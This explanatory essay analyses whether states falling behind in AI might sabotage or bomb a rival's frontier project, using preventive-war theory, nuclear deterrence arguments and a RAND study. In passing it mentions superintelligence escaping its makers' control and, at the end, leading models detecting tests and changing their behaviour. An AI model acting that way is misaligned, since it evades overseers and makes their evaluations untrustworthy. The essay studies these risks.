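# Would China or Russia Use Force to Stop a Rival's Advanced AI Project?

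## The rivalry over AI and what an attack on a rival project would mean

The United States and China are competing to build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI), and people in both capitals describe the other side's progress as a danger to their own security. Some strategists argue that a state which expects a rival to gain overwhelming power from AI may try to wreck the rival's project before it succeeds, by sabotage or, at the extreme, by bombing. China and Russia are the usual candidates for the attacker because American companies lead in AI, but the same reasoning could lead the United States to attack a Chinese project.

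Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks, though definitions vary. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, defines it loosely as human-level performance on a wide variety of tasks. In 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, set a far higher bar, defining AGI as AI that "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task" (quoted in Lovely, *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*). Most others would call that superintelligence, which *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) defines as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A government that took AGI in the loose sense as its signal to act would have to act sooner than one that waited for superintelligence.

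An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in AI capability driven by AI systems that do AI research. Alan Turing suggested in 1951 that a machine with human abilities would soon surpass people, and the mathematician I. J. Good later described the cycle of self-improvement. Hendrycks and colleagues illustrate it with 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working at 100 times human speed. Experiments would still take chips and time, so the gain in overall progress could be much smaller than the gain in research labor. But Hendrycks and colleagues point out that even a tenfold speedup would fit a decade of AI development into a year.

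The first state to build advanced AI might hold a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on all the others, which Hendrycks and colleagues call a strategic monopoly. They distinguish this from a lesser outcome in which AI-made weapons let a state subdue its adversaries but leave their nuclear deterrents intact. Because China and Russia both have nuclear weapons, it matters a great deal which outcome they expect.

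The question of attack goes back to books about superintelligence. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked whether the first project to build superintelligence could gain a decisive strategic advantage over the rest of the world. Ten years later the congressional commission's top recommendation was a "Manhattan Project-like program", named after the American effort that built the atomic bomb, to acquire AGI. In March 2025 Hendrycks and colleagues responded that China would not sit idle through such a programme, and proposed deterring bids for AI dominance by threatening sabotage. By September 2026 the rivalry had become a public quarrel. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, wrote that a Chinese lead in AI would gravely endanger the world, and asked Washington to keep its restrictions on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. China's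 Foreign Ministry accused him of "fearmongering", according to The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026), while President Trump called efforts to slow AI down a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China pull ahead. That weekend Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, published his own essay. Rao (2026), in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*, counts six risks in it, including one to the security of the political regime. Chen also wrote that "certain nations and organizations" could now find software flaws at scale, endangering China's critical infrastructure. The quarrel was over chips, copying and the pace of development, and none of these reported remarks threatened an attack.

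### The parts of a frontier AI project

A frontier project is one that builds the most capable AI of its day. It needs compute, the computing power developers use to train and run AI, which comes mostly from specialised chips in data centres. Analysts often measure compute in H100-equivalents, each equal to the performance of one H100, a chip from the American company Nvidia.

The data centre is the largest physical part of an AI project. In March 2025 the leading system was Colossus, which belonged to Elon Musk's company xAI and held 200,000 AI chips. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) puts its hardware at $7 billion and its power demand at 300 megawatts, as much as 250,000 households, and finds that both cost and power needs had been doubling every year. The largest data centre in late 2026, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, is much bigger. *Huawei Horinger*, by the AI research institute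 Epoch AI, describes a data centre in Inner Mongolia that belongs to Huawei, China's leading chip designer. It estimates that the site has about 81,000 H100-equivalents, a power capacity of 170 megawatts and a capital cost of $6.4 billion. Those estimates rest partly on satellite imagery, so outsiders can already judge the scale of such a site from orbit. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives Horinger just 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2, which implies that the American site has more than 1.1 million H100-equivalents. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts the world total at 17.1 million and finds that it has been more than tripling each year.

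Stanford HAI also counts 5,427 data centres of all kinds in the United States, over ten times as many as in any other country. Ownership of AI chips is much more concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held about 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

Each large site needs a large power supply, with substations and transformers that connect it to the grid. Transformers are a weak point because, as Hendrycks and colleagues note, a burnt-out one can take years to replace. China has an advantage in electricity, since it generates about twice as much as the United States. But Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that power cannot make up for missing chips, and that China's real shortage is of advanced chips and memory.

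Advanced AI chips come through a narrow supply chain. Nvidia's chips account for over 60 percent of the world's AI compute, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, including Nvidia's. The most advanced chipmaking machines come from a single Dutch firm, ASML. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* explains that the chips also need a special kind of very fast memory, which China cannot yet make enough of. An attack on this supply chain would hurt the attacker as well as the target. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States.

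An AI project produces a file of model weights, the numbers inside an AI model that training has adjusted. Anyone with a copy and enough suitable chips can run the model, so a thief who takes the weights has the finished product. Bombing the building may destroy only hardware if the company keeps a copy of the weights elsewhere.

The last part is people, a few thousand researchers and engineers with know-how that isn't written down. DeepSeek, one of China's best-known AI companies, had a twentieth of Anthropic's headcount at the end of 2025, according to Qian. The flow of talent also favours the United States. Of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025.

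### Kinds of attack

A preemptive attack is made in the belief that a rival is about to strike, such as bombing an airfield while crews load the planes. A preventive attack aims to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, when no assault is imminent, such as bombing a laboratory that might yield a weapon in two years. On these definitions almost any attack on an AI project would be preventive, since training a model is not an assault on anyone. Writers on AI use the words loosely. Hendrycks and colleagues write of "preventive sabotage" in their paper, but of "preemptive sabotage" in *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, an essay they published in TIME the same week. The difference matters because an imminent assault is the traditional ground for claiming self-defence, and a preventive attacker does not have it. The case is harder to classify if a leader is sure that a rival's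 intelligence explosion has begun and that a disarming blow will follow within weeks, because that leader would think of their own strike as preemptive.

Attacks also differ in whether the attacker means to be seen. Covert sabotage is damage done in secret, through a cyberattack, an insider or tampered supplies, so that the attacker can deny it. A kinetic strike is physical destruction with missiles, bombs, drones or other weapons. Between and around these lies a range of acts, and strategists call such a range, in order of severity, an escalation ladder. One plausible ordering for AI looks like this:

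| Act | Effect on an AI project | Can the attacker deny it? |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Weights, code or plans leak; work continues | Usually |
| Covert cyberattack | A training run fails, or yields a worse model | Often, since ordinary faults also spoil runs |
| Insiders or tampered supplies | Chips, cooling or software break down | Often |
| Large cyberattack on a data centre or its power grid | The site goes dark for days or longer | With difficulty |
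| Physical sabotage by agents | Transformers, cables or cooling plant need replacing | Sometimes |
| Kinetic strike on a data centre or power station | Chips and buildings are gone | Hardly ever |
| Kinetic strike on chip factories | New chips stop coming, for every customer | Hardly ever |

Espionage helps a trailing state catch up without damaging the leader's project, whereas sabotage and bombing only slow the leader. Theft alone would therefore be a poor remedy for a state that fears permanent subjection, unless it could steal fast enough to keep up.

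Some efforts to narrow or widen the gap fall short of attack. American export controls on chips are one example. Distillation is another, more contested one, in which a developer puts millions of questions to a stronger model and trains its own model to imitate the answers. This copies the stronger model's abilities without damaging anything. In September 2026 the FBI, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency described distillation by Chinese developers as "aggressive, malicious". China's Commerce Ministry called the claims groundless and said that many AI companies use the technique.

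### Where the three states stand in late 2026

American companies lead in AI, by well under a year on most estimates. According to Epoch AI, whose index combines results from many tests, every frontier model since 2023 has come from the United States, and Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, placed DeepSeek V4 Pro, a strong Chinese model, about eight months behind in April (CAISI, 2026). These comparisons mostly date a model from its public release, but American companies often hold their best models back for months. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* therefore adds about two months to a measured gap of six or seven.

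The gap looks wider in the newest figures. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported in late November that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a widely used composite of tests, while the best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. The article forecasts that the lag will reach as much as nine months, because the US government has tightened the rules on renting chips to Chinese firms and American companies have become better at blocking distillation. Part of the widening comes from a recent change to the index's tests, which put Chinese models slightly further behind.

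Other accounts put China almost level with the United States. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in a state newspaper, put the performance gap at around 3 percent in October. El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026), which carries a comparison by Bloomberg Businessweek, says that China leads on some indicators and that Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3 practically matched Anthropic's most advanced model. Businessweek also had seven models build an online coffee shop. Most got every function right, at costs from $4.08 for a model from the Chinese company Alibaba to $48.99 for Anthropic's. The test is good evidence about price but weak evidence about the frontier, because a task that most models complete perfectly cannot show which of them is stronger. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the British and American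 government institutes tested Kimi K3 in July and found it significantly below the most recent frontier models at hacking, an ability that bears directly on sabotage.

The gap in compute is far larger than the gap in models. In late October Epoch AI estimated from customs records that 72 percent of the AI compute supplied since 2022 had gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, including China's own chips. The gap is wider between leading companies. The top American labs have roughly 16 times the compute of the Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese rent abroad, according to an Institute for Progress estimate cited by ChinaTalk. Chinese chip production will not close the gap soon. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026 and, in its analysis of Huawei's prospects, puts Nvidia's usable high-speed memory at 73 times Huawei's.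 Smuggling makes up some of the shortfall. Epoch AI's median estimate is that chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s were smuggled into China through 2025, about a third of all China's compute, though the true number could be less than half that or more than double.

Chinese labs have so few chips that they ought to be further behind than they are. The Institute for Progress calculates that the compute gap alone should put them about 13 months behind, and that distilling American models makes up roughly half of that lag. If that is right, China's closeness to the frontier depends a good deal on access to American models.

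A seven-month lead would matter little at the present pace. But under the tenfold speedup that Hendrycks and colleagues imagine, a leader who entered an intelligence explosion seven months early would make nearly six years' worth of ordinary progress before the follower began. It is uncertain whether Beijing sees the contest this way. Lovely found nothing in the commission's 2024 report to support a commissioner's claim that China was racing towards AGI, and CNAS now says AGI is moving up Beijing's list of priorities but is not yet the main goal.

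Russia is far behind the United States and China in AI. According to Epoch AI's figures, all other countries together account for about 18 percent of the recent supply of compute. Hendrycks and colleagues wrote in TIME that Vladimir Putin "has little chance" of obtaining superintelligence first. Good figures for Russia alone are scarce, but it probably has no AI project whose loss would hurt it as much as losing a frontier project would hurt the United States or China. A threat to wreck Russian data centres in return would therefore do little to deter Moscow.

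## Why a state falling behind in AI might choose to attack

War is destructive for everyone who fights it, so it is puzzling that governments ever knowingly choose it. If two states know roughly how a war between them would end, they could agree to that outcome in advance without fighting. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, showed that such a settlement exists under very broad conditions. Suppose two states dispute something worth 1, each has an even chance of winning a war over it, and each would lose 0.1 from the fighting. Each then expects 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 from war, so both would prefer any division that gives each of them more than 0.4.

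Fearon found essentially two ways clear-headed leaders could still end up at war. One is that each side knows more about its own strength than the other does, and has reasons to hide or exaggerate it. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Japan's leaders knew how much their army had improved, while Russia's leaders, believing Japan would not dare attack, refused to compromise. Japan could not easily correct them, because the Russians had no reason to believe a boast and explaining the war plan would have spoiled it. A government with a secret hacking tool would face much the same problem, since a rival that saw the tool at work could repair the flaw it relied on.

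War can also result from a commitment problem. A rising state cannot credibly promise not to exploit its future strength, so a bargain that would avoid war may fail. In Fearon's account, this can happen even when states understand each other's motives and those motives never change, because no higher authority exists to hold the stronger state to its word. Fearon thought fear of a rival's future strength was a more common cause of war than fear of imminent attack. He cited the historian A. J. P. Taylor, who judged that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 started as a preventive war.

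Powell (2006) extended the idea to disputes over things that cannot be divided, which he argued are also commitment problems. Being first to superintelligence seems indivisible in this way, though the winner could still promise to share the benefits or leave other states alone. On Powell's reasoning, the problem is that nobody could make the winner keep that promise. A forum essay, *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, applies Fearon's argument to superintelligence and concludes that commitment problems add significantly to the risk of war before one state develops it.

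### The condition for preventive war

A simple model shows when waiting becomes worse than fighting. In each period, the state that is falling behind (the decliner) and its rival (the riser) divide a prize, such as territory, influence or security. A payoff next period is worth d times the same payoff this period, where d, the discount factor, is a little below 1. If holding the whole prize forever is worth 1, then holding it for this period alone is worth 1 − d, and holding it from next period onwards is worth d.

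If the declining state goes to war now, it wins the prize for good with probability p and loses c_D by fighting. War is therefore worth p − c_D to it.

If the decliner waits, its chance of winning a later war falls to p′. The riser can try to buy peace today, but the most it can hand over is the whole prize for one period, which is worth 1 − d. After that it bargains from its new strength. A later war would give the riser 1 − p′ − c_R, where c_R is its own war cost, so it will never concede more than p′ + c_R. Waiting is therefore worth at most (1 − d) + d(p′ + c_R), and the decliner fights if

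p − c_D > (1 − d) + d(p′ + c_R).

Rearranged, this becomes p − dp′ > (1 − d) + c_D + dc_R. The decliner attacks only if the fall in its military prospects exceeds both sides' war costs plus whatever the riser can concede in advance. Even a riser that sincerely wants peace may be unable to offer enough, because it can guarantee only today's share.

War occurs under more conditions in Fearon's own version, because the riser makes every offer. From the second period on, the riser offers the decliner just enough to prevent a war, which is p′ − c_D, or nothing if that number is negative. (Multiplying Fearon's one-off war costs by 1 − d puts them on the scale used here.) The condition above is stricter because it assumes the decliner would get the best possible deal later. If the decliner still prefers war, it would also prefer war under any other deal.

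Nobody has measured the real values, but suppose for illustration that p is 0.5, both war costs are 0.1 and d is 0.9. Suppose also that the riser's AI would cut the decliner's chance of winning to 0.05. Fighting now is worth 0.4 to the decliner, and waiting is worth at most 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.15, or 0.235, so the decliner does better by attacking.

If the shift has only a probability q of happening, and power otherwise stays as it is, waiting can yield at most 0.64 − 0.405q. War is then better than waiting only when q exceeds about 0.59. The table shows several cases, with Fearon's harsher assumption in the last column.

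| Case | Fight now | Wait, and get the best later deal | Wait, and let the riser dictate terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shift in power | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| Even odds of the shift | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Certain shift | 0.40 | 0.235 | 0.10 |
| Certain shift, but war costs the decliner 0.4 | 0.10 | 0.235 | 0.10 |

If the rising state will dictate terms, the threshold for q drops from 0.59 to about 0.17. A government that expects dictated terms will therefore fight on much weaker evidence than one that expects a tolerable deal.

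The cost of war matters just as much. If c_D is 0.4, no value of q makes war worthwhile, even under the harsher assumption, where a shift that is certain to happen produces only a tie. On this scale, 0.4 is about the same as losing the whole prize for the first five periods, and a nuclear exchange could easily be worse.

The shift also has to be very large. With the original costs, p′ must fall below about 0.23 before attacking is better than waiting, so a modest AI advantage would not be enough. A faster shift makes attacking more attractive, because a rising state whose power will arrive in weeks has only weeks of concessions to offer first. If d rises to 0.99, the value of waiting for a certain shift falls from 0.235 to about 0.16.

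The model treats an attack as a full war that settles the dispute for good, but a cyberattack or a strike on a data centre would be much smaller and would not settle it. The attacker might lose far less, provided that the victim's response stayed limited. But the victim could rebuild, so the strike would only delay the shift. In the example, preventing the shift forever is worth about 0.4 to the decliner, and delaying it by one period is worth about 0.04. A strike that causes a one-period delay therefore makes sense only if the attacker's expected losses, including those from a possible larger war, are below 0.04.

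Delaying a rival helps a state more if it can use the time to catch up. China trails the United States by an average of seven months, according to Epoch AI, so setting American companies back by a year might put China ahead. Russia has no comparable project, so a delay would only postpone the outcome it feared, unless Moscow used the time to protect its nuclear forces or was willing to strike again.

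### How AI could cause so large a shift

Bostrom argues that whether the leading AI project gains a decisive strategic advantage depends on how far ahead of the next project it is and how long the takeoff lasts. Takeoff is the time AI needs to go from roughly human ability to superintelligence. If it lasts decades, ideas leak, rivals copy them and several projects advance together. If it lasts days, a project even a few months behind will probably not have begun its own takeoff when the leader finishes, and the leader can use its superintelligence to stay ahead or shut the others down. A takeoff of months or years could go either way.

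A lead in AI does not automatically give a state power over others. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) give two conditions for what they call a decisive military advantage. The leap in military capability must be extremely rapid, because rivals could match a gradual one or interfere while it was under way. It must also undermine existing deterrents, especially nuclear weapons. Even a country with the strongest economy and conventional forces could not dictate to a rival that could still destroy its cities.

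Enthusiasts for AGI have suggested several ways it could deliver such dominance. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and Perry World House, the political scientist Karl Mueller lists four: military and cyber power that others cannot defend against, defences that stop even a large nuclear attack, explosive economic growth, and propaganda strong enough to reprogram a rival's politics.

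The nuclear possibilities worry strategists most, because China and Russia both depend on a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack. That ability depends largely on keeping weapons hidden on submarines, which are hard to find at sea, and on trucks, which can move before an enemy locates them. One fear is that AI could combine signals from satellites, undersea sensors and intercepted messages to find all these weapons at once, allowing the leading state to destroy them in a first strike. The other is that AI could design a missile defence that stops any that survive. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) adds that such fears could make states quick to attack in a crisis even if the fears were unjustified.

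### Whether AI could defeat a nuclear deterrent

In a 2025 essay, thirty years after his paper on war, Fearon argues that AI will probably not undo nuclear deterrence. He starts from the fact that nuclear weapons let a country destroy its enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has about 7 percent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion. In an earlier age it would have been nearly helpless without a powerful ally. Fearon compares old wars between great powers to wrestling matches, which the stronger side usually won. He compares nuclear crises to auctions, in which each side bids by accepting more risk and the side that cares more about the issue can outbid a stronger one. Even spectacular economic growth from AI would not let the leading country avoid these contests over risk.

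A disarming first strike would have to destroy several submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores of weapons at nearly the same moment. Thousands of steps would have to go right the first time, and nobody could rehearse the whole operation under real conditions. Fearon therefore doubts that even a brilliant AI could reliably estimate the strike's chance of success. The defender could make the strike harder by using decoys, perhaps designed by AI. If submarines became easy to detect in the oceans, the nuclear powers could station them in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal or Lake Qinghai, out of reach of antisubmarine forces.

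A cyberattack on the systems that control nuclear weapons looks more promising, since it might not require missiles. Fearon replies that states can isolate these systems from outside networks more strictly than they do now, and protect the necessary radio messages with strong encryption and random codes printed on paper. The systems would also be disabled only temporarily, so the attacker would still need to destroy the weapons or topple the government before the defender recovered.

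He considers perfect missile defence even less likely. Hypersonic missiles and weapons released from orbit can change course unpredictably, and each added decoy costs the attacker little. A desperate state could also deliver nuclear weapons without missiles, by smuggling small devices into its rival's cities in advance or releasing underwater drones near major ports. Concern about American missile defence appears to have contributed to Russia's work on Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a very long range.

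These examples reflect the limits of what intelligence can do. If a general picks an attack route by tossing a coin in private, no AI can know the route before the order goes out. AI also cannot break the laws of physics, and a clever weapon design still has to be funded, manufactured and agreed on by quarrelling organisations before it becomes a working force.

Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, reaches much the same view by looking at conventional war. Germany's defeat of France in 1940 depended on deception and enormous risk. If the French and British had understood the plan sooner, they could have cut off the advancing army. AI might have identified the best plan available, but that plan would still have been a gamble. Weisiger adds that opponents develop countermeasures to every useful weapon, such as the jammers and netting used against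 drones in Ukraine, and that military superiority did not let the United States impose its preferred governments on Iraq and Afghanistan.

Rendall and colleagues object that a threat may be hard to conceive of without being improbable. They also cite a comparison with gorillas, who could hardly have worked out in advance how people would defeat them. Fearon partly anticipates this. He doubts that AI could brainwash or blackmail the people who run a nuclear arsenal, but admits he has no answer if it could. But the gorilla argument would apply to any defence, so it gives a government no way to judge how likely its deterrent is to fail.

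The timing objection is stronger. Moving submarines, building decoys and finding new ways to deliver warheads can take years, while an intelligence explosion might take months. Fearon says that the speed of countermeasures would depend on politics and organisation. But the leader must also build and deploy the sensors, interceptors and missiles that its AI has designed, and a rival that notices this can start on its own countermeasures. The danger would be greatest when software did most of the damage, because software is the only part of the attack that needs few new factories.

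AI could raise the odds of a successful first strike without making success nearly certain, and this may be more worrying than the prospect of a perfect strike. Fearon's 1995 paper describes two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight a duel, though each would most like to shoot the other in the back. If the advantage of shooting first exceeds their combined losses from a fight, no peaceful arrangement holds. Smaller advantages still reduce the number of deals that both sides will keep. His 2025 essay accordingly describes a planned nuclear first strike as unlikely, and a crisis in which each side fears the other is about to strike as the greater concern. It also warns that states may respond to AI with an expensive and dangerous nuclear arms race.

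If Fearon is right about nuclear deterrence, a nuclear-armed state that falls behind in AI loses only a little of its ability to protect its vital interests, and the case for attacking the leading state's AI project mostly disappears. In the worked example, after a fall from 0.5 to 0.4, waiting is still worth as much as 0.55, well above the 0.4 from war. Weisiger draws the same conclusion for policy, provided that political leaders share his view. If they believe that AI will cancel their nuclear deterrent, they may attack even if they are wrong.

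### Why racing could provoke the attack

Katzke and Futerman address their argument to Americans who want a national project to reach superintelligence before China. These advocates assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. They also assume that states care most about survival and understand what superintelligence would mean for it, since otherwise China would have no reason to race. Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions for the sake of argument and consider what they imply for China or Russia. A state that wants to survive, and knows that its rival is about to gain complete military dominance, has a strong reason to stop the rival.

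American advocates have done little to calm that fear. Katzke and Futerman quote Amodei's hope for "robust military superiority" leading to an "eternal 1991". The Soviet Union collapsed that year, so the phrase could sound especially threatening in Moscow.

They see three ways in which the United States might race without running a serious risk of war:

- Its rivals might fail to notice how important superintelligence is. But then they would not be racing, and the United States would have no reason to race either.
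- It might hide its progress. Katzke and Futerman think this unlikely, because rivals can watch energy use, construction, supply chains and the movements of researchers.
- Its rivals might believe that they could win the race themselves. That requires a very close contest, in which the United States would have no lead to spend on making its AI safe.

Better security at the American project could make force more attractive to China, which has less reason to attack if it can keep up by stealing the project's research and model weights. Moving the whole project into a few heavily guarded sites would help against spies, but it would also make the project an easier target for missiles.

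Katzke and Futerman admit that an attack that drew full nuclear retaliation would be as bad for the attacker as letting the Americans win. But they argue that the attacker might expect a limited strike, using cyberattacks or conventional weapons, to lead only to a limited war. They also cite a war game about an AI race in which the runners-up regularly entered direct military conflict with the leader. The game shows that people who think about the problem readily consider attacking the leader, but it is weak evidence of what governments would do, because the players did not risk the destruction of their own cities.

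The argument is conditional, so it is strongest against people who hold both assumptions. Anyone who thinks nuclear deterrents will survive can reject it, but must then give up the main military reason for racing. It is hard to believe both that superintelligence would put China at America's mercy and that China would let America build it without trying to stop it.

Katzke and Futerman are more hopeful than the commitment problem would suggest. They think even the winner of the race might regret building superintelligence, because it could escape its makers' control or give a few people unchecked power at home. They therefore describe the race as a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers mutual restraint but will race if it expects the other to. If they are right, inspections that prove nobody is building superintelligence would be enough to keep the peace. Inspections would not be enough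 in Fearon's model, because the rising state gains from its new strength and will use it.

Their own example shows how fragile mutual restraint is. Suppose American leaders see a 10 percent chance of losing control if they build superintelligence, and a 20 percent chance that China will build it if they don't. If they regard a Chinese victory as no better than losing control, they will build it. Each side will hold back only if it is fairly sure that the other is holding back too.

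### From fear to a decision to attack

A trailing state's worst fear is that the leader would use its advantage to threaten that state's survival. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, call this trampling. They stress that a decisive strategic advantage may not be technically possible, since the leader would have to reduce the harm from retaliation to a level it could bear. But an adversary that believed it could be trampled might still risk nuclear war to prevent it. It might also blame the American government for what American companies do. When Google DeepMind's AlphaGo program reached superhuman skill at the board game Go, Chinese military researchers treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power.

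Patell and Guest also explain why a state falling behind could put little trust in its rival's promises. A penalty that would restrain the United States today might seem trivial once AI had made the country much richer and stronger. Leaders change, and so do their aims, especially when complete dominance becomes possible. An aggressive government would also willingly make sacrifices to show restraint, because avoiding an attack now is worth even more to a state that plans to dominate later.

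Uncertainty makes a rival easier to reassure. It may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States is on course to get one, or that the United States would use one for trampling. If a leader thinks each of these is 70 percent likely to be true, given the ones before it, the chance of being trampled is about 34 percent. By the thresholds in the worked example, that is too low to justify war if the leader expects the best later deal, but high enough if the leader expects dictation. Modest changes in trust could change the decision. A rival may also expect any American advantage to be temporary, in which case a promise would only need to last until the rival caught up.

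Mueller points out that AI can cause a war only if it makes leaders more interested in using force and deterrence then fails, meaning that the leaders decide force would help them. Most rivalries never reach that point, because leaders tend to avoid risks that they know to be large. One worrying precedent he names is Japan, which chose a disastrous war in 1941 out of strategic desperation. He can imagine Chinese leaders feeling something similar if they faced a decisive loss in AI. He expects large wars to remain the easiest to deter and small or deniable attacks to be harder to deter, but a small attack can grow into a large war.

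Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks as harmless as running computers in a warehouse. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis. They think an attack would be most likely if it became evident that the rival's leading AI systems were undergoing an intelligence explosion.

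Patell and Guest write that writers on preventive conflict over AI "vary dramatically" in how likely they think it is, with Hendrycks and colleagues at the high end and Zachary Burdette and his colleagues at RAND at the low end. Under the model, such disagreements can arise because people who think that AI will probably break nuclear deterrence, and that sabotage would do the attacker little harm, will expect attacks, while people who doubt either claim will expect few. None of the four authors who argue from theory (Fearon, Mueller, Weisiger and Powell) offers data that could settle how likely an attack over AI is.

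The trailing state also has choices besides war and submission. Mueller thinks Chinese leaders may not want to stop an American project. They could let American companies do the expensive pioneering work, steal the results through espionage, and try to put the technology to use faster than the United States does.

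## Whether leaders would believe the threat and see it in time

A leader will attack a rival's AI project only if they believe it threatens their country, and they can act in time only if they can tell how close it is to success. Experts offer little firm guidance on either point. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 specialists, who estimated a 50 percent chance that AI could outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. More than half saw at least an even chance that technological progress would then become over ten times faster within five years. Many forecasters now expect AGI within a decade, and a few researchers think it already exists. Leaders could therefore get conflicting advice about whether AGI is decades away or already here.

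Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction because nobody has experienced it. Some leaders already talk as if the stakes were enormous. President Trump declared that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", though he could have meant markets as easily as military dominance. AGI does not yet seem to be Beijing's main goal, but *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, predicts that China's awareness will grow greatly in the coming years as AI becomes more capable and its effects more obvious.

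### The RAND study of preventive attack

The most direct study of how such beliefs could lead to an attack is *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a working paper by Burdette and Demelash (2025) from the American research institute RAND. They assume rapid progress towards AGI and examine its political consequences. According to a summary by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2025) in his newsletter, *Import AI 430*, four variables determine the pressure to attack.

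- **The expected shift in power.** The danger is greatest if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the change to be rapid and the first state's lead to last. If AI instead spreads slowly through economies and armed forces, a trailing state has time to catch up.
- **How well an attack would work.** If AGI requires a few enormous data centres, an attacker has obvious targets. If developers can build it at many smaller sites, destroying one of them achieves little.
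- **What an attack would cost.** This includes the weapons and agents the attacker uses up, but retaliation and escalation matter far more. The study suggests investing in "dispersed, hardened, and redundant data centers", which would make an attack both more expensive and less effective.
- **Whether conflict seems inevitable.** A leader who expects a stronger rival to attack later, or to make extreme demands, has more reason to fight now. Britain let the United States overtake it around 1900 without a war, partly because few people in London expected the Americans to use their strength against Britain itself.

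These variables correspond closely to the terms of the preventive-war model, but the study puts more weight on perception, since a leader can be wrong about all four and still attack. In the study's most dangerous case, a leader believes both that AGI will leave their country permanently at the mercy of enemies committed to its destruction and that force can prevent this without starting a general war. A leader who held only the first belief would be frightened but would see no use in attacking.

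Burdette and Demelash examine three scenarios and conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. They also find that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one. If American companies reach AGI first, the United States would have the monopoly to protect, and a Chinese project would be the more likely target. They consider a Chinese or Russian attack on an unfinished American project less likely.

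A state that already has AGI no longer has to guess whether the technology is possible or what it can do. It may also have better cyber weapons and better defences against retaliation. A trailing state would still have to act on a forecast, against an opponent that might be about to become much stronger.

The study's estimate of low risk is a judgement based on theory and scenarios, since there is no data on wars over AGI. The estimate also leaves room for smaller attacks. RAND's published version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, says that war is unlikely but compares motives in terms of "preventive attacks". Years of covert sabotage that never led to war would be consistent with both findings.

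### What outsiders can see of an AI project

An intelligence service can track the physical side of an AI project fairly well. Data centres take many months to build and are too large to hide from satellites, as Epoch AI's estimates for Huawei's Horinger site show. Chips are harder to track, and Epoch AI's estimate of the number smuggled into China has a very wide range.

The software is much harder to observe. Suppose a company finds a training method that needs only a sixteenth of the usual compute. That would roughly cancel the advantage that the top American labs have over Chinese ones, and no satellite would detect it. To discover it, a rival would have to steal the code, recruit an insider or notice that the company's models had become surprisingly good for their cost.

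| Part of the project | How outsiders might follow it | What they would still not know |
|---|---|---|
| Buildings and cooling | Satellite images | Which chips are inside |
| Power supply | Grid connections and substations | Whether the chips are training a model, serving customers or doing research |
| Chips | Customs records, suppliers, company accounts | How many more the company has smuggled in or rented abroad |
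| Released models | Direct testing | How good its unreleased models are |
| Algorithms | Spies, stolen files, departing staff | Nearly everything, without such access |
| AI systems doing AI research | The same, plus indirect hints | When it began and how fast it is going |

The last row matters most, because an intelligence explosion is the event a frightened leader would most want to detect. It might need no new construction. A company could move chips from serving customers to running AI systems that do research, and the building would look the same and use about as much electricity. Customers might find it harder to buy access, or the company's researchers might stop publishing, but both could also happen at a company that was short of chips or worried about theft.

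Rendall and colleagues point out that AI, unlike planes or missiles, is hard to count, and that tests of its abilities are imprecise and often inaccurate. Two governments could look at the same evidence and reach opposite conclusions about who was ahead. Test results might mislead both the developer and a spy who stole them, because leading models can often detect when they are being tested and sometimes change their behaviour.

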